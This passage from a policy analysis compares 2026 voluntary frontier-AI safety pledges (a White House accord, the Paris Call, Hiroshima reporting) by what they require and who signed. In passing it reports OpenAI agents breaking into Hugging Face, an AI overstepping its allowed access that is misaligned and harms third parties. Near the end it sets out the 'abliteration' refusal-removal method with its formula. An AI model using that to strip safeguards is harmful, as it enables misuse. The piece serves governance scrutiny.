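The federal government has other ways to put pressure on a company. In June it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models over a single jailbreak, and it could do something similar to a company that ignored the accord. That penalty would be severe, and without agreed rules about when it applies, nobody can tell what would trigger it. This is hard on companies and makes the penalty a weak deterrent.

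### Arguments over self-policing

The accord's defenders mostly present it as a beginning. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump opposes federal legislation for now, and none of the bills in Congress has passed.

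The fourth layer may be the strongest practical argument for the accord. Under American company law, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore warnings of serious danger. Once a board committee has a written report that a safeguard doesn't work, its members have a personal reason to get the safeguard fixed.

That depends on the warning reaching them. On the day of the signing, as Duball recounts, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Those employees had done roughly what an internal team would do under the accord's second layer. The accord says such a team should be "empowered", but it doesn't give it the right to go over executives' heads or delay a launch.

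Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even Amodei, who signed, said afterwards that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

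### Who signed the Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Official lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories, and notes that the declaration remains open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out one of the companies, Sakana AI. Together, the lists name nine governments and ten companies that had signed by 10 November.

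The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions.

The official texts also differ slightly. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not. The word appears in a description of what the participants agreed on, so omitting it doesn't remove a duty.

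### Firm promises and loose ones

The declaration has three commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially "dangerous misuse", which includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second covers responsibility and accountability, and the third covers sharing information about incidents. Each commitment includes some promises that outsiders could check and some wording that leaves the signatories discretion.

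| Subject | What an outsider could check | Wording that leaves discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common framework | Whether the signatories produce one | "building on existing frameworks", with no deadline |
| 1. Publishing test results | Whether results appear in a standardised format and in a shared public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; what the repository "could encompass" |
| 2. Safety standards | Whether companies show "strict compliance" | Only standards "established or recognized" by national authorities |
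| 2. Disclosure | Whether developers disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No set level of detail or date |
| 2. Outside evaluation | Very little | "where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "consistent with existing practices" |
| 2. Shutdown | Whether developers can stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| 2. Removal of safeguards | Nothing | Developers "acknowledge the risk" |
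| 2. Company governance | Very little | Developers are "committed to working on" a clear structure |
| 2. Liability for large-scale damage | Nothing | Governments "recognize the need" for clear laws |
| 3. Sharing incidents | Nothing yet | "recognize the value", "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| 3. Whistleblowers | Whether governments offer secure, confidential channels | Concerns about "systemic risks", on "reasonable grounds" |

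The force of the toughest-sounding promise, strict compliance, depends on where a company operates. The declaration adds little in the European Union, where developers already have legal duties, and the promise requires nothing in a country whose authorities have neither set nor recognised any standards.

The wording on outside evaluation is particularly weak. In September, Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic and the British government have since signed the declaration, but Anthropic could decline again and argue that a test wasn't appropriate or that it already had arrangements with American testers.

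A standard format for test results would make safeguards easier to compare. At present, one tester reports how many hours it took to find a universal jailbreak, and another reports the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused. Nobody can convert one figure into the other. If every signatory reported both, with the testers' access and effort, readers could at least see which safeguards had faced the harder test. But companies could still spoil the comparison by calling their worst results sensitive and withholding them.

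The shutdown promise is one of the firmest for developers because it covers training and internal use as well as products on the market. But it helps only once somebody knows something is wrong. OpenAI says it didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face reported it.

The signatories have agreed only to consider whether they need a new mechanism for incidents, so a company that discovered a dangerous jailbreak on 10 November had no new place to report it. Governments took on the clearest duty in this part by promising channels for whistleblowers.

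Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk. Two companies could therefore publish identical results showing that their models help novices make a weapon, and both would keep their promises even if one released its model and the other held back.

Macron defended the declaration by arguing that governments and companies have to act together. He said the participants had agreed to better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts and more responsibility for developers. The text similarly says that no state or company can manage these risks alone. This is a fair reason to start with common tests, since countries can hardly agree on a limit before they can measure the same thing. But it is also a reason to set a date for the tests, which the declaration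 doesn't do.

### Reports under the Hiroshima process

The Paris Call cites the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, as part of its groundwork. The Hiroshima code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to identify risks, test their systems, report incidents and label AI-made content, among other things. Since 2025, the OECD has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they do this, so the process already has something like a standard format.

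Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies. The round also included companies that rarely feature in debates over frontier models. Readers can compare the organisations' answers to see whether each uses outside testers for red-teaming or has a policy on reporting incidents.

Comparisons of quality are much harder. Companies answer largely in their own words, so one may describe its testers and methods while another says it tests "regularly". The questionnaire doesn't require them to run the same test or report a common score. The answers are also self-reported, a weakness they share with the documents that Wang and colleagues scored for the White House commitments.

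### Who stays outside

The major developers have made quite different sets of promises:

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code, safety chapter | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
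| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

A missing signature is weak evidence about a company's safeguards. Amazon signed neither of the autumn texts, but it has a safety framework and shares information through the Frontier Model Forum. Mistral signed the Paris Call, although in early 2025 METR listed it among the companies that had not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

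In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. These promises resemble the White House commitments of 2023 more than the Seoul commitments, because they don't require a company to define a level of risk at which it would withhold a model. The Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but METR listed all three among the companies without a framework.

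Chinese companies must also follow Chinese law, which regulates generative AI services for the public and has a strong focus on prohibited content. Restricting content is a different aim from stopping a foreign criminal who has downloaded a model. The EU's AI Act applies more broadly than any of these pledges because it covers companies that offer their models in the EU, whether or not they have signed a pledge.

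Models with downloadable weights are a problem for both autumn texts, wherever the developer is based. Under the accord, companies monitor their models during deployment, but a developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer. The shutdown promise in the Paris Call also excludes those copies, because it covers only operations within the developer's control.

The Paris Call does mention "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse. Someone runs the model on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, and records its internal activity as lists of numbers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *r*, that is associated with refusing. If *x* is the model's activity and *r* has length 1, the edit is:

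new activity = *x* − (*r* · *x*)*r*

This removes the part of the activity that points along *r*. For example, with only two numbers, if *r* is (0, 1), an activity of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The user can build the change into the weights permanently, with far less computing than training the model took, and the model keeps most of its other abilities.

Developers who signed the declaration acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". Those benefits include letting researchers study such a model without asking permission, as British and American government testers could with Kimi K3. The declaration could still have called for developers to test a version without refusals before they publish the weights, since attackers will soon have one. It could also have called for Hugging Face, a signatory that hosts models for others,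 to say what it will do about copies with their safeguards removed.

A broader agreement would have to include the governments that stayed away from Paris. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The United States and China would both have a say in such a framework. They would also have to agree on who may inspect an AI company on their territory. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call addresses this.
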